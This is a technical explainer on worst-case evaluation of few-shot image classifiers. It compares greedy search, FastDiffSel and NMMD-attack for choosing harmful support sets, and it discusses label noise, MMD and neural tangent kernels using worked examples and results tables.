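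As a rough approximation, suppose that accuracy over all 10¹³ sets is Gaussian, with LR-DC's mean of 68.96% and standard deviation of 10.15 points. An accuracy of 5% is then 6.3 standard deviations below the mean. The chance that a random set scores that low is about 1.5 in 10¹⁰, so the pool would contain about 1,500 such sets, but a tester would need almost 7 billion random draws on average to find one. At 60 milliseconds per episode, the time that Lee and colleagues measured for prototypes, this would take about 13 years.

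This is only an illustration, because it combines a σ from miniImageNet with the size of a CIFAR-FS pool. That σ also includes variation between classes and between query images, both of which stay fixed when an adversary searches a single task. The number of very bad sets depends heavily on how much of the spread comes from the support images alone.

| Assumed σ for the support images | Sets scoring 20% or less | Sets scoring 5% or less |
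|---|---|---|
| 10.15 (the full spread) | about 7 million | about 1,500 |
| 8.7 (without the noise from 75 queries) | about 90,000 | about 1 |
| 7.2 (half the original variance) | about 50 | almost certainly none |

In the last row, the worst set in the pool would score about 16%, which is still below random guessing and 21 points below the worst of Fu and colleagues' 500 episodes. A σ of about 7 points is also realistic for at least some methods, since CoOp's σ averaged 6.95 points in Kang and colleagues' one-shot tests with the classes and queries fixed. The weakest assumption is that scores follow a Gaussian distribution. Five hundred episodes can only confirm that shape to about three standard deviations below the mean, and the calculation extends it to six or more. The real tail could be thinner or, as the five-shot results suggest, fatter.

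A search has an advantage over random draws because it can build on the sets it has already tried. Two one-shot support sets that share four of their five images also share four of their five prototypes, so they tend to fail on many of the same queries. An adversary can therefore keep the images that do the most damage and replace the others one at a time. Agarwal and colleagues found the sets that gave below-chance accuracy this way, after trying only a tiny fraction of the 10¹³ possibilities.

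## Finding a bad training set by greedy search

Agarwal and colleagues use a greedy search, which changes one image of the support set at a time and always chooses the replacement that lowers accuracy most at that moment. The search has five steps.

1. Draw a random support set from the pool.
2. Take the first class and put each of its pool images into the support set in turn, leaving the other images alone. Adapt the model to each of these sets and measure its accuracy on the query set.
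3. Keep the image that gave the lowest accuracy.
4. Move on to the next class, with the new image in place, and repeat steps 2 and 3. With more than one shot, do this for every position in the support set and skip images that the set already contains.
5. After a full pass through the positions, make two more, each starting from the set that the previous pass produced.

The same search finds the best support set if step 3 keeps the image with the highest accuracy instead. A reimplementation should follow the order of steps given here, not the printed pseudocode, which puts the random draw inside the loop. Each pass would then start over and lose the previous pass's result.

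A single pass of the search can sharply reduce accuracy, as it did in the task with snails, red peppers, beds, plains and telephones. With the pool's first snail image and random images for the other four classes, MetaOptNet classified 73.5% of the 1,000 queries correctly. Using the worst of the 400 snail images instead lowered accuracy to 53.8%, and adding the worst red pepper image lowered it to 37%. After the rounds for bed, plain and telephone, accuracy was 2.9%.

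The classifier still got more than half of the queries right when it was trained on the most harmful of the 400 snail images and four random ones. Its accuracy collapsed only when the search chose all five images, picking each one after the first to go with those already chosen.

### What the search costs

At one shot, a pass through five classes with 400 candidates each takes 2,000 adaptations, so three passes take 6,000. At ten shots, there are 50 positions instead of five, and each has 391 candidates because the class's nine other images are excluded, so three passes take 58,650 adaptations. The number of possible support sets grows far faster, from about 10¹³ at one shot to about 10⁹⁷ at ten.

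On one V100 graphics processor, one search pass for MetaOptNet with a support vector machine took about 3 minutes at one shot, 18 at five and 43 at ten. At ten shots, three passes take over two hours per task, and 100 tasks take about nine days. R2D2, which has a smaller network, took 1, 6 and 20 minutes per pass on FC100. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a more sophisticated search that gives every pool image a continuous weight and pushes most weights to zero, but they found the greedy search faster and more efficient.

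### Where the search can get stuck

A greedy search stops improving once no single replacement lowers accuracy further. The result is a local minimum, so a much worse set that differs in two or more images may exist.

A prototype classifier with one-dimensional embeddings can show this. The pool holds two snails, at 1 and 6, and two telephones, at 9 and 4. The queries are snails at 0, 2 and 7 and telephones at 3, 8 and 10. With one support image per class, each query gets the label of the nearer one.

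| Snail image | Telephone image | Queries classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 of 6 |
| 6 | 9 | 5 of 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 of 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 of 6 |

The result depends only on which telephone is in the random draw, because the first round replaces the snail. If the draw includes the telephone at 9, the search picks the snail at 1. Changing the telephone would then only help the classifier, so the search stops at 4 of 6 correct. If the draw includes the telephone at 4, the search picks the snail at 6 and reaches the true worst case, 2 of 6. Either unusual image alone shifts the boundary to a place that happens to suit the unusual queries, while the two together put the prototypes in the wrong order.

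Agarwal and colleagues suspect that poor local minima on one task explain why prototypes looked slightly more robust than other methods at five shots on CIFAR-FS. To choose the number of passes, they ran ten passes on five random ten-shot tasks with three learners. Accuracy fell steeply at first and levelled off after about three passes, though more passes could still lower it a little. Accuracy levels off when single replacements no longer lower it much, which can happen at a local minimum as well as at the global one. Repeating the search from several random draws would help to distinguish the two.

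The published counts also show how far individual searches got. One CIFAR-FS search visited 3,991 distinct sets, which is the random draw plus 399 new sets in each of ten rounds. Three passes have 15 rounds, so the other five only repeated sets already tried. Barring ties, the last replacement therefore came in the first round of the second pass, and later rounds found no single change that did more damage. An R2D2 search on miniImageNet visited 5,986 sets, which is the random draw plus 399 new sets in each of the 15 rounds, so it was still replacing images in its third pass.

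This problem doesn't arise when a task has only one support image, because a tester can try every image. *Cross-domain Few-shot Segmentation with Transductive Fine-tuning* (2022) reports this experiment for a model that outlines objects after seeing one outlined example. For each of 20 classes, every test image served once as the example, with the rest as queries. The gap between the best and the worst example averaged 49.4 points of IoU, a measure of how well two outlines overlap. The task differs from classification, but these are the true extremes because every image was tried, and the examples are unaltered photographs.

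### Results for six learners

Agarwal and colleagues ran the search on six learners: prototypical networks, R2D2, MAML, Meta-Curvature (a variant of MAML that also learns to transform the gradient before each step) and two versions of MetaOptNet, one with ridge regression and one with a support vector machine (SVM). They used the CIFAR-FS, FC100 and miniImageNet datasets, with 400 pool images and 200 query images per class.

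The table gives percent accuracy for MetaOptNet-SVM. The worst and best columns are means over 500 tasks at one shot and 100 tasks at five and ten shots, so "worst" is the accuracy with the worst support set the search found for a typical task. The average column comes from random support sets in 1,000 tasks.

| Dataset | Shots | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 1 | 5.27 | 70.79 | 87.65 |
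| CIFAR-FS | 5 | 14.92 | 83.98 | 93.36 |
| CIFAR-FS | 10 | 22.24 | 87.11 | 93.56 |
| FC100 | 1 | 5.29 | 38.19 | 60.14 |
| FC100 | 5 | 5.75 | 54.45 | 74.01 |
| FC100 | 10 | 9.54 | 60.52 | 77.03 |
| miniImageNet | 1 | 4.82 | 59.03 | 80.38 |
| miniImageNet | 5 | 9.52 | 75.54 | 85.41 |
| miniImageNet | 10 | 15.93 | 80.16 | 90.63 |

With one training example per class, higher average accuracy did not protect a learner from bad training sets. Average accuracy ranged from 32% to 71% across the six learners and three datasets, but accuracy after training on the worst set the search found was always between 4.5% and 7.3%. This held whether adaptation changed the whole network or only the last layer.

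Random testing had found much milder failures. Fu and colleagues tested prototypes on 500 random one-shot episodes from miniImageNet, and the lowest accuracy in any episode was 19.76%. Agarwal and colleagues' prototypical networks had nearly the same average accuracy (53% against 54%), but the search reduced their accuracy to 4.69% on an average task.

In the best column, one well-chosen image per class gave about the same accuracy as ten random ones on all three datasets: 87.65% against 87.11% on CIFAR-FS, 60.14% against 60.52% on FC100 and 80.38% against 80.16% on miniImageNet. The search selected these sets using the same queries on which they were scored, so the comparison somewhat favors them.

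All of these learners used networks of four or twelve layers, trained from scratch on 60 or 64 classes. Current practice starts from much stronger embeddings. According to *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a well-regularised linear classifier on modern frozen features now gives the best accuracy, and more elaborate methods add little on the same features. The greedy search would work unchanged on such a classifier, but its results could be quite different. Better embeddings may leave fewer harmful images to find, and a class name, which an adversary who controls only the images can't choose, can replace some labelled images. The 2026 comparison by Kang and colleagues does not settle this, because it draws training sets at random instead of searching for bad ones.

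### How much more examples help

Extra images should dilute the influence of each bad one. On CIFAR-FS they did, but on FC100 the searched worst case barely moved.

| Learner | CIFAR-FS, 1 shot | 5 shots | 10 shots | FC100, 1 shot | 5 shots | 10 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 5.91 | 13.88 | 26.26 | 7.32 | 7.51 | 10.51 |
| Meta-Curvature | 4.73 | 9.29 | 16.95 | 6.53 | 5.17 | 8.35 |
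| Prototypes | 5.06 | 18.28 | 27.32 | 5.25 | 5.57 | 9.93 |
| R2D2 | 6.14 | 14.73 | 29.30 | 6.13 | 6.72 | 12.00 |
| MetaOptNet-Ridge | 5.17 | 16.81 | 32.10 | 5.44 | 5.97 | 11.56 |
| MetaOptNet-SVM | 5.27 | 14.92 | 22.24 | 5.29 | 5.75 | 9.54 |

Between one shot and ten, mean worst-case accuracy across the six learners rises from 5.4% to 25.7% on CIFAR-FS and from 5.2% to 16.1% on miniImageNet, but only from 6.0% to 10.3% on FC100. Going from one shot to five on FC100 raised MetaOptNet-SVM's average accuracy by 16 points and its worst-case accuracy by half a point. FC100's test classes are harder to tell apart, which fits Agarwal and colleagues' general explanation that the classes lie too close together relative to their spread.

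Learners also remain vulnerable on CIFAR-FS with ten images per class. In the worst case, five of the six end up only slightly above the 20% expected from guessing, and average accuracy has risen as well. For MetaOptNet-SVM, the gap between average and worst-case accuracy was 65.5 points at one shot and 64.9 at ten. On FC100, the gap grew from 32.9 to 51.0 points.

These ten-shot figures may also be too optimistic. With 50 positions to fill, a greedy search has many more ways to miss the worst training set, so part of the improvement could come from a weaker search rather than a more robust classifier. MetaOptNet-Ridge's average of 32.10% on CIFAR-FS has a standard deviation of 16 points across 100 tasks, so on many of them the worst case found was still below chance. Agarwal and colleagues expect the gap to narrow with enough support data, but their experiments stop at ten shots.

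### Outliers, wrong labels or ordinary images

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the search does not work by finding mislabelled images, which would be a fault in the datasets and not in the learners. The images they display have correct labels and mostly look typical, the search still succeeds with ten images per class, and it finds a large number of bad sets.

The pools almost certainly contained some wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in CIFAR-100's test set and showed each flagged image to five workers. For 585 of the 10,000 test images, fewer than three of the five accepted the given label. At that rate, a pool of 400 images would contain about 23 doubtful labels. For 318 of the 585, a majority agreed on the same other class, or about 13 per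 pool. Both numbers are minimums, because the workers saw only the flagged images. The errors may also cluster in certain classes. *Robust and On-the-fly Dataset Denoising for Image Classification* (2020) reports many training images labelled "leopard" that clearly show tigers or black panthers.

miniImageNet is probably worse. *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels* (2022) notes that it inherits mislabelled images from ImageNet, along with odd viewpoints, pictures of several objects and classes that are nearly synonyms. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated ImageNet's validation set and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class. Most of miniImageNet must come from ImageNet's training images, since the validation set has only 50 per class. If those are about as bad, a pool of 400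 holds nearly 50 images with wrong labels.

A search for harmful images would tend to favour mislabelled ones. *Meta-learning algorithms for Few-Shot Computer Vision* (2019) describes an experiment in which swapping the labels of random pairs of support images seriously reduced accuracy for every method. Selecting for failure can also concentrate label errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found that 11.1% of ImageNet validation images had a wrong label, compared with 28% of those that one standard network misclassified and 61% of those that all 66 classifiers misclassified. Guo selected test images that models misclassify, whereas the adversary selects training images that make a model misclassify others, so the parallel is not exact. The result is still a good reason not to assume that images picked for the damage they do have the same error rate as the pool.

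Agarwal and colleagues' success at ten shots rules out the idea that each class has just one or two freak images. It doesn't rule out wrong labels, since 23 doubtful images per class are more than enough to fill ten places.

Looking at the images is a more direct check, but the sets shown are all one-shot sets, and CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports that when workers relabeled CIFAR-100's training images, about 40% of their labels differed from the official ones in most batches. Choosing among 100 classes is much harder than confirming that a picture shows a snail, so 40% overstates how often a visual check would go wrong. Even so, a quick look at such a small image is not strong evidence about its label.

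The displayed sets do support the claim that harmful sets of correctly labelled images exist, because a few clean examples are enough to show this. With the worst sets displayed, MetaOptNet-SVM scores 6.3% on CIFAR-FS, 4.0% on FC100 and 5.8% on miniImageNet. Agarwal and colleagues judge every label in these sets correct and find only a few images odd, such as a greyscale "girl" and a "nematode" that looks as big as a truck. Basu and colleagues' finding about side views also suggests that such sets exist, since a side view is an ordinary, correctly labelled photograph.

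The averages in the tables are less reliable, because nobody has reported checking the labels in all the sets behind them. Guo's results suggest what such a check might show. At least 50 of the 66 classifiers misclassified each of some 5,700 validation images, and 36 other models classified only 22% of these images correctly. The same models did better on the 444 images that two independent relabelings agreed show only the labelled class, but still classified only 44% of them correctly. Searching a pool with verified labels would show whether the worst cases in few-shot learning also become less severe.

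### Counting the bad sets

Finally, Agarwal and colleagues point to how many support sets gave low accuracy. In the CIFAR-FS search, 3,335 of the 3,991 sets visited gave an accuracy below 50%. The counts on miniImageNet look similar. For MetaOptNet-SVM, 4,403 of 5,188 sets scored below 40%.

There are too many different sets for all of them to depend on the same five images, but the sets overlap heavily. Of the 3,991 sets, 3,192 come from the third round or later, and each of those contains at least two images that the search had already picked because they lowered accuracy. In one search that Agarwal and colleagues plot round by round, once the first two classes had their worst images, no image in the third class's pool could bring accuracy back up to 50%.

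The 84% figure therefore describes the sets along the search's path, not how common bad sets are in the pool. Over 1,000 random one-shot tasks on CIFAR-FS, MetaOptNet-SVM averaged 70.79 ± 0.69% accuracy. If the ±0.69 is a 95% confidence interval, the standard deviation across tasks is about 11 points, and under a Gaussian, accuracy would fall below 50% on only about 3% of tasks.

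## Faster selection from large pools

Greedy search adapts the model once for every image it considers, which makes it too slow for large datasets. With five classes, five shots and 400 pool images per class, three passes take 29,700 adaptations. Meta-Dataset's largest tasks have 500 support images, and with 1,300 candidates for each place, three passes would take about two million adaptations. Basu and colleagues introduced FastDiffSel, which adapts the model only once and uses the result to estimate how much harm each image would do. NMMD-attack doesn't adapt the model at all and selects the images that differ most from the rest of the pool.

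### A weight for every image

FastDiffSel begins with a classifier that learns from the whole pool at once, with a separate weight for each image.

1. Give every pool image a random starting weight.
2. Average the embeddings of each class, using these weights, to get the class's prototype.
3. Classify the queries with these prototypes and compute the loss.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, and move all the weights one step in the direction that raises the loss.
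5. Shrink the weights of each class until their absolute values add up to no more than k, the number of shots.
6. Put the k images with the highest weights in each class into the support set.

The gradient in step 4 has a simple form. Let zᵢ be the embedding of image i and W the sum of the weights in its class, so that the prototype is c = Σwᵢzᵢ / W. Raising wᵢ slightly moves the prototype towards zᵢ at a rate of (zᵢ − c)/W. By the chain rule,

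∂L/∂wᵢ = g · (zᵢ − c) / W,

where L is the loss and g is its gradient with respect to c, the direction in which moving the prototype raises the loss fastest. An image's weight therefore rises if the image lies on the harmful side of the prototype and falls if it lies on the other side.

For a prototype classifier with squared distances, the harmful direction for class j is

g_j = 2 Σ_q (1[q belongs to j] − p_j(q)) (c_j − q),

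where the sum runs over the query embeddings q and p_j(q) is the probability that the classifier gives to class j. Queries of class j push the prototype away from themselves, and queries of other classes pull it towards themselves. A query that the classifier already gets right with confidence has almost no effect.

In the toy example with two snails, two telephones and a snail query at (4, 3), setting all weights to 1 puts the snail prototype at (2, 2) and the telephone prototype at (7, 3). The classifier then assigns the query a 98.2% probability of being a snail.

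| Pool image | zᵢ − c | g | ∂L/∂wᵢ | Selected at one shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snail (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | (−0.072, −0.036) | +0.018 | yes |
| Snail (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (−0.072, −0.036) | −0.018 | no |
| Telephone (6, 2) | (−1, −1) | (−0.108, 0) | +0.054 | yes |
| Telephone (8, 4) | (1, 1) | (−0.108, 0) | −0.054 | no |

The selected pair is the one that made the classifier call the snail a telephone. FastDiffSel found it without ever testing it.

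### Step size and projection

Basu and colleagues tried learning rates between 0.01 and 500 and chose 200, which produced the hardest tasks. That is very large for neural network training, but it probably works here because the formula divides by W. With 400 images per class and starting weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, W is about 200, so the learning rate roughly cancels the division. With a much smaller learning rate, the random starting weights would determine the ranking.

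The random start otherwise has little effect. Under the same assumption, the weighted prototype of 400 images is only about 3% of a standard deviation from the plain average along any direction. This may be why Basu and colleagues call their method deterministic even though it starts with random numbers.

Step 5 stands in for the real constraint, which allows at most k non-zero weights per class. Enforcing that exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. FastDiffSel limits the sum of the absolute weights instead, the l1 norm, which tends to set most weights to zero. The projection subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every weight and sets any weight smaller than λ to zero:

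w̄ᵢ = sign(wᵢ) · max(|wᵢ| − λ, 0).

It sets λ so that the remaining sizes add up to k. For example, if k is 2 and the weights after the gradient step are 3, 1.5, 0.4 and −1, then λ is 1.25 and the weights become 1.75, 0.25, 0 and 0.

Subtracting the same number from all the positive weights doesn't change their order, so the top two images are the same as before the projection. With only one gradient step, the projection in step 5 can change the selection only by creating ties. If the first weight were 5 instead of 3, λ would be 3 and only the first image would keep a positive weight, so the others would tie for second place. A reimplementation can avoid such ties by ranking the images before the projection.

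### Where a single step falls short

Without the projection and the small influence of the starting weights, FastDiffSel picks the k images from each class that lie farthest along a single direction, g. It computes g while every other class still has its average prototype.

The one-dimensional example from the greedy search shows what this can miss. The pool holds snails at 1 and 6 and telephones at 9 and 4, and the queries are snails at 0, 2 and 7 and telephones at 3, 8 and 10. Equal weights put the prototypes at 3.5 and 6.5, which classify four of the six queries correctly. The two errors, the snail at 7 and the telephone at 3, produce almost all of the gradient and push the prototypes apart, so FastDiffSel picks the snail at 1 and the telephone at 9.

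| Training set | Loss on the queries | Queries classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool, equal weights | 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Snail at 1, telephone at 9 (selected) | 64 | 4 of 6 |
| Snail at 6, telephone at 4 (true worst case) | 64 | 2 of 6 |

The loss rises from 24 to 64 only because the classifier becomes more confident about its two existing errors, and accuracy doesn't fall. The true worst case has almost the same loss, so even a perfect search for the highest loss could select either set. FastDiffSel finds the true worst case only if the starting weights put the two prototypes very close together or in the wrong order.

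Real tasks have more queries, which makes loss track accuracy better. Basu and colleagues sampled 600 tasks from each of two datasets of everyday objects, CURE-OR and ORBIT, and compared accuracy with the inverse of the loss. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both measures put the tasks in the same order. This supports using loss as a general guide to difficulty, but even with a strong correlation over all tasks, the two measures can still rank the very worst ones differently.

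### FastDiffSel against greedy search

Basu and colleagues compared the two methods on fifty 5-way 5-shot tasks from each of the ten datasets in Meta-Dataset, using the same queries for both. The model was a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It was first trained on ImageNet without labels, using a method called DINO, and then trained further as a prototypical network. For this comparison, greedy search also maximised the loss instead of minimising accuracy.

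Average accuracy was similarly low with greedy search and FastDiffSel on every dataset. Greedy search took between 20 and 200 minutes per task on one A5000 graphics processor. At that rate, the 2,400 tasks in Basu and colleagues' benchmark would have taken between one and eleven months. FastDiffSel was at least 20 times faster. Its speedup ranged from one to two orders of magnitude across the ten datasets and was greatest for large pools such as ImageNet and the sketches of Quick Draw.

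FastDiffSel cuts the number of adaptations from tens of thousands to one, but the speed-up is far smaller than that. Adapting a prototype classifier only requires recomputing an average, and both methods must run the network on the pool images at least once, so the adaptations probably account for only part of the time. Greedy search would be at a greater disadvantage with a classifier that needs training on each support set. FastDiffSel saves time by taking a single step with prototypes, which need no training. Its continuous weights don't explain the speed-up, since the continuous weighting that Agarwal and colleagues tried was slower than greedy search.

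Similar averages over 50 tasks don't show that either method comes close to the lowest possible accuracy. Both could miss it by a wide margin, and on a single task one might do much better than the other. The comparison also favours FastDiffSel because the tested model classifies by prototypes, the rule FastDiffSel uses to compute its gradient. For a classifier that fine-tunes the whole network, that gradient is only an approximation.

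Meta-Dataset's usual tasks are larger, so Basu and colleagues could compare FastDiffSel only with random sampling. Over 600 tasks per dataset, the support sets it selected gave lower average accuracy than random ones on all ten datasets, with drops of up to 50% on some, such as Quick Draw.

### Selecting images by their distance from the pool

FastDiffSel still needs labelled queries to tell which direction is harmful. *Worst-case Few-shot Evaluation*, a submission to the ICLR 2023 machine learning conference, proposed NMMD-attack, which does without them. It looks for the support set that is least like the full training set while keeping the same number of images in every class:

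S* = argmax_S MMD(S, D), with |S_c| = k for every class c,

where D is the full training set, which serves as the pool. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two collections of data. Yang, Adamczewski and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Neural Tangent Kernels (DP-NTK) for Privacy-Preserving Data Generation*, define it through a feature map φ, which turns each image into a vector. The distance is the length of the difference between the two average vectors:

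MMD(S, D) = ‖mean of φ(x) over S − mean of φ(x) over D‖.

A kernel is a function κ(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′) that measures how similar two images are under this feature map. The squared distance equals the average kernel value within S, plus the average within D, minus twice the average between the two, so it can be computed even when φ has infinitely many dimensions.

With the linear kernel, φ(x) is x, and MMD is the distance between the means of the two sets. Take a class with five images whose features are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a mean of 3.2. The pair farthest from the pool is 3 and 10, whose mean of 6.5 is 3.3 away from the pool's mean. The table compares the linear kernel with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which gives points more than about three units apart a similarity near zero.

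| Pair | Mean | MMD, linear kernel | MMD, Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 10 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0.56 |
| 2 and 10 | 6 | 2.8 | 0.45 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.59 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.34 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.59 |

Of the ten pairs, the pair 2 and 3 is the closest to the pool under the linear kernel but ties for the farthest under the Gaussian kernel. Its mean is nearly the same as the pool's, but two neighbouring points represent the pool's spread badly. An attack that maximises MMD therefore depends heavily on the kernel.

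### The neural tangent kernel

NMMD-attack uses a kernel that reflects how a neural network learns. The neural tangent kernel compares two images by the gradients of the network's output f with respect to all its parameters θ:

κ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

If the network f takes one small training step on image x′ with squared error, its output for another image x changes by approximately −η (f(x′) − y′) κ(x, x′), where η is the step size and y′ is the label of x′. The kernel κ thus measures how much learning from one image changes the prediction for another.

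One example is the two-parameter network f(x) = a · max(0, bx), with a = 2 and b = 1. Its gradient with respect to (a, b) is (x, 2x) for positive x and (0, 0) for negative x. The kernel between 1 and 3 is 3 + 12 = 15, so a training step on 1 also changes the output for 3. The kernel between 1 and −3 is 0, and the same step does not change the output for −3.

In a real network, the gradient is a vector with one number per parameter, often many millions of them. For a sufficiently wide network with suitable starting values, the kernel stays nearly constant throughout training. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Active Learning by Leveraging Training Dynamics*, use the resulting equivalence: such a network, trained by gradient descent, predicts like kernel regression. After long training, its prediction for an image x is

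f(x) = κ(x, X) κ(X, X)⁻¹ Y,

where X holds the training images and Y their labels. R2D2's ridge regression gives the same formula if κ is the linear kernel on the embeddings and the penalty is zero. For methods that train only a linear head on frozen embeddings, the neural tangent kernel of that head is in fact the linear kernel, since the gradient of w · z with respect to w is simply z. The full kernel is more relevant to methods that update the whole network, such as MAML and full fine-tuning. Real networks have limited width, however, and their kernel can change as they train, so it describes only roughly what they will learn.

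### Why a distant set might cause errors

MMD can also be defined as the largest difference between a function's average values on the two collections, over all functions of limited size, where the kernel defines size. Yang and colleagues explain that, with the neural tangent kernel of a wide network, the small functions are those the network can learn by gradient descent in a limited time. MMD with this kernel therefore measures how well the network can learn to tell the support set from the pool in that time.

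*Achilles-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) connects this distance to error by comparing a classifier f_S, trained on a chosen subset, with a classifier f, trained on the full training set. The argument has three steps.

1. The error of f_S is at most the error of f plus the share of images on which the two disagree.
2. Both classifiers fit the subset, so they agree almost completely there.
3. If the subset resembles the full dataset, they should also agree on most other images. MMD, plus a constant for the complexity of the classifiers, limits how much the disagreement can grow.

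Leaving out the smaller terms, the result is

error(f_S) ≤ error(f) + MMD(S, D) + margin term + complexity constant.

This is an upper bound, so it can guarantee that a nearby set is safe but not that a distant set is harmful. An adversary who maximises MMD removes the guarantee without necessarily causing any errors. A distance of 3.3, as in the linear example, also gives no guarantee, because an error rate never exceeds 1.

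The other terms are weak points too. MMD handles smooth functions well, but whether two classifiers agree is a yes-or-no function that changes abruptly, and the complexity constant has to cover the difference. With one image per class, f_S and f can agree on all five support images and disagree on most others, even if the average features of the five match the pool's. In that case the constant must be large. The margin term is a constant times √((|H| ln m + ln(2/δ))/m), where m is the smallest distance from an image to the decision boundary, |H| measures the complexity of the classifiers and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. This term cannot be right as printed, because ln m is negative when m is below 1, so a large |H| makes the number under the square root negative.

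### Distant sets that do no harm

A support set can be far from the pool in a direction unrelated to the classes. Suppose the snails have an average embedding of (0, 0) and the telephones have an average of (4, 0). The first coordinate separates the classes, and the second might represent brightness. The table shows two possible support sets for a prototype classifier, with distances under the linear kernel.

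| Support set | Snail prototype | Telephone prototype | MMD without labels | MMD with labels | Effect on classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually bright images | (0, 10) | (4, 10) | 10 | 7.1 | none |
| Each class resembles the other | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 2.8 | reverses every prediction |

Making all the images brighter moves both prototypes by the same amount, and the boundary between them stays at 2 on the first axis. In the other set, each class moves to where the other one was. The two shifts cancel in the overall average, so the distance is zero even though the classifier assigns every image to the wrong class.

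Yang and colleagues, who use MMD to generate artificial data, avoid this cancellation by multiplying the kernel on images by a kernel on labels, so that each class contributes its own average. This gives the second set a distance of 2.8, but the harmless set's distance is still more than twice as large.

NMMD-attack measures how far a support set is from the training set, but the queries may come from a different distribution. If the pool contains mostly front views of objects and the queries show them from the side, a support set of side views will be far from the pool but may be the best one available.

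*A Challenging Benchmark for Low-Resource Learning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of *Achilles-Bench*, describes an even simpler selection method. The method trains a small network for a single pass over the full dataset, then takes the k images with the highest loss in each class. The selected images look different from the rest. In a random sample of CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, 56% have a sky background, whereas more than half of the selected ones have a white background. A strong network can still cope with a training set this unusual if it has enough images.

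The table shows the resulting accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, averaged over three runs. One model is a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and the other is a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, trained from scratch.

| Images per class | Pretrained transformer, random set | Pretrained transformer, high-loss set | ResNet-18, random set | ResNet-18, high-loss set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
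| 20 | 79.84 | 57.62 | 30.54 | 10.79 |
| 50 | 87.92 | 81.05 | 39.18 | 10.64 |
| 200 | 95.30 | 95.22 | 53.67 | 15.87 |
| 500 | 97.20 | 96.85 | 65.47 | 33.20 |
| 2,000 | 97.86 | 98.01 | 79.40 | 78.14 |

With 200 or more images per class, the unusual training sets hardly affect the pretrained transformer, while ResNet-18 still loses 32 points at 500. With 20 images per class, the transformer loses 22 points and ResNet-18 drops to the level of random guessing. Most few-shot tasks use even fewer images. The unusual training sets come from a search for high loss, not high MMD, so they don't test NMMD-attack directly. Wang, Ma and colleagues report adding a human check to exclude mislabelled images.

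### Minimising the same distance to find good sets

Other researchers use MMD to choose helpful training data. *CRUMB* (Heredge, Villani and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that read a table of labelled examples and predict new rows without further training. These models slow down when the table is long, so CRUMB groups similar test rows and picks a small set of training rows for each group. It adds one row at a time, favouring rows that are close to the test group and unlike the rows already in the set.

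On 51 datasets, with a tenth of the training rows, CRUMB had an average rank of 2.98 among five methods, compared with 3.74 for random selection and 2.20 for using all the rows. Its lead over a method that groups the training rows instead of the test rows grew from 4.9% to 17.1% as Heredge and colleagues made the test data less like the training data. This suggests that a small distance from the queries helps, at least for tables, but it doesn't show that the largest distance from the pool does the most harm.

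A quick way to look for distant sets would be to reverse CRUMB's rule and prefer images that are far from the pool and similar to those already chosen. Like other greedy methods, this could miss the farthest set. For example, with the Gaussian kernel and the features 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, it would pick 10 first because that is the most distant single point. Adding 0 or 3 would then give a pair at a distance of 0.56 from the pool, the most it could reach, while the pairs (0, 1) and (2, 3) are each at 0.59.

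### What each method needs and optimises

| | Greedy search | FastDiffSel | NMMD-attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity it optimises | accuracy on the queries | loss of a prototype classifier on the queries | distance from the full training set |
| Labelled queries | needed | needed | not needed |
| Access to the model | adapt it and count its errors | compute embeddings | compute gradients for all parameters |
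| Adaptations (5-way 5-shot, 400 images per class) | 29,700 | 1 | none |
| How it handles combinations | picks each image to suit the rest of the set | ranks each class's images separately | compares the set's average with the pool's |

NMMD-attack suits an attacker who can't predict the queries. Such an attacker might not need the trained network either. Yang and colleagues note that, in the limit of infinite width, the neural tangent kernel depends on the network's architecture and not on its weights. But the infinite-width kernel ignores everything the network learned in pretraining, and most of the accuracy of modern few-shot classifiers comes from that.

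An evaluator already has the queries and gains little from leaving them out. FastDiffSel can use them to look for training images that cause errors, and greedy search can then start from the set it finds. Greedy search replaces an image only when accuracy falls or stays the same, so the combined result is never worse for the adversary than FastDiffSel's alone. The evaluator still has to adapt the real classifier to the final set and measure its accuracy, because neither prototype loss nor MMD measures the error rate of the model under test.

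## Why ordinary images can produce a bad classifier

A correctly labelled image can mislead a classifier if its embedding lies closer to another class than to its own. Unless the classes are very far apart, each class contains a few such images, and an adversary choosing a one-shot training set needs only one per class.

### True labels and reversed predictions

Suppose embeddings have one dimension. Snail and telephone embeddings follow Gaussian distributions with means of −2 and +2, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is at 0, and it classifies 97.7% of images correctly. As in the earlier one-dimensional example, each query gets the label of the nearer support image.

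| Snail image | Telephone image | Queries labelled "snail" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | below 0 | 97.7% |
| 0.2 | 2 | below 1.1 | 90.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | below 0.25 | 97.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | above 0.15 | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | above 0 | 2.3% |

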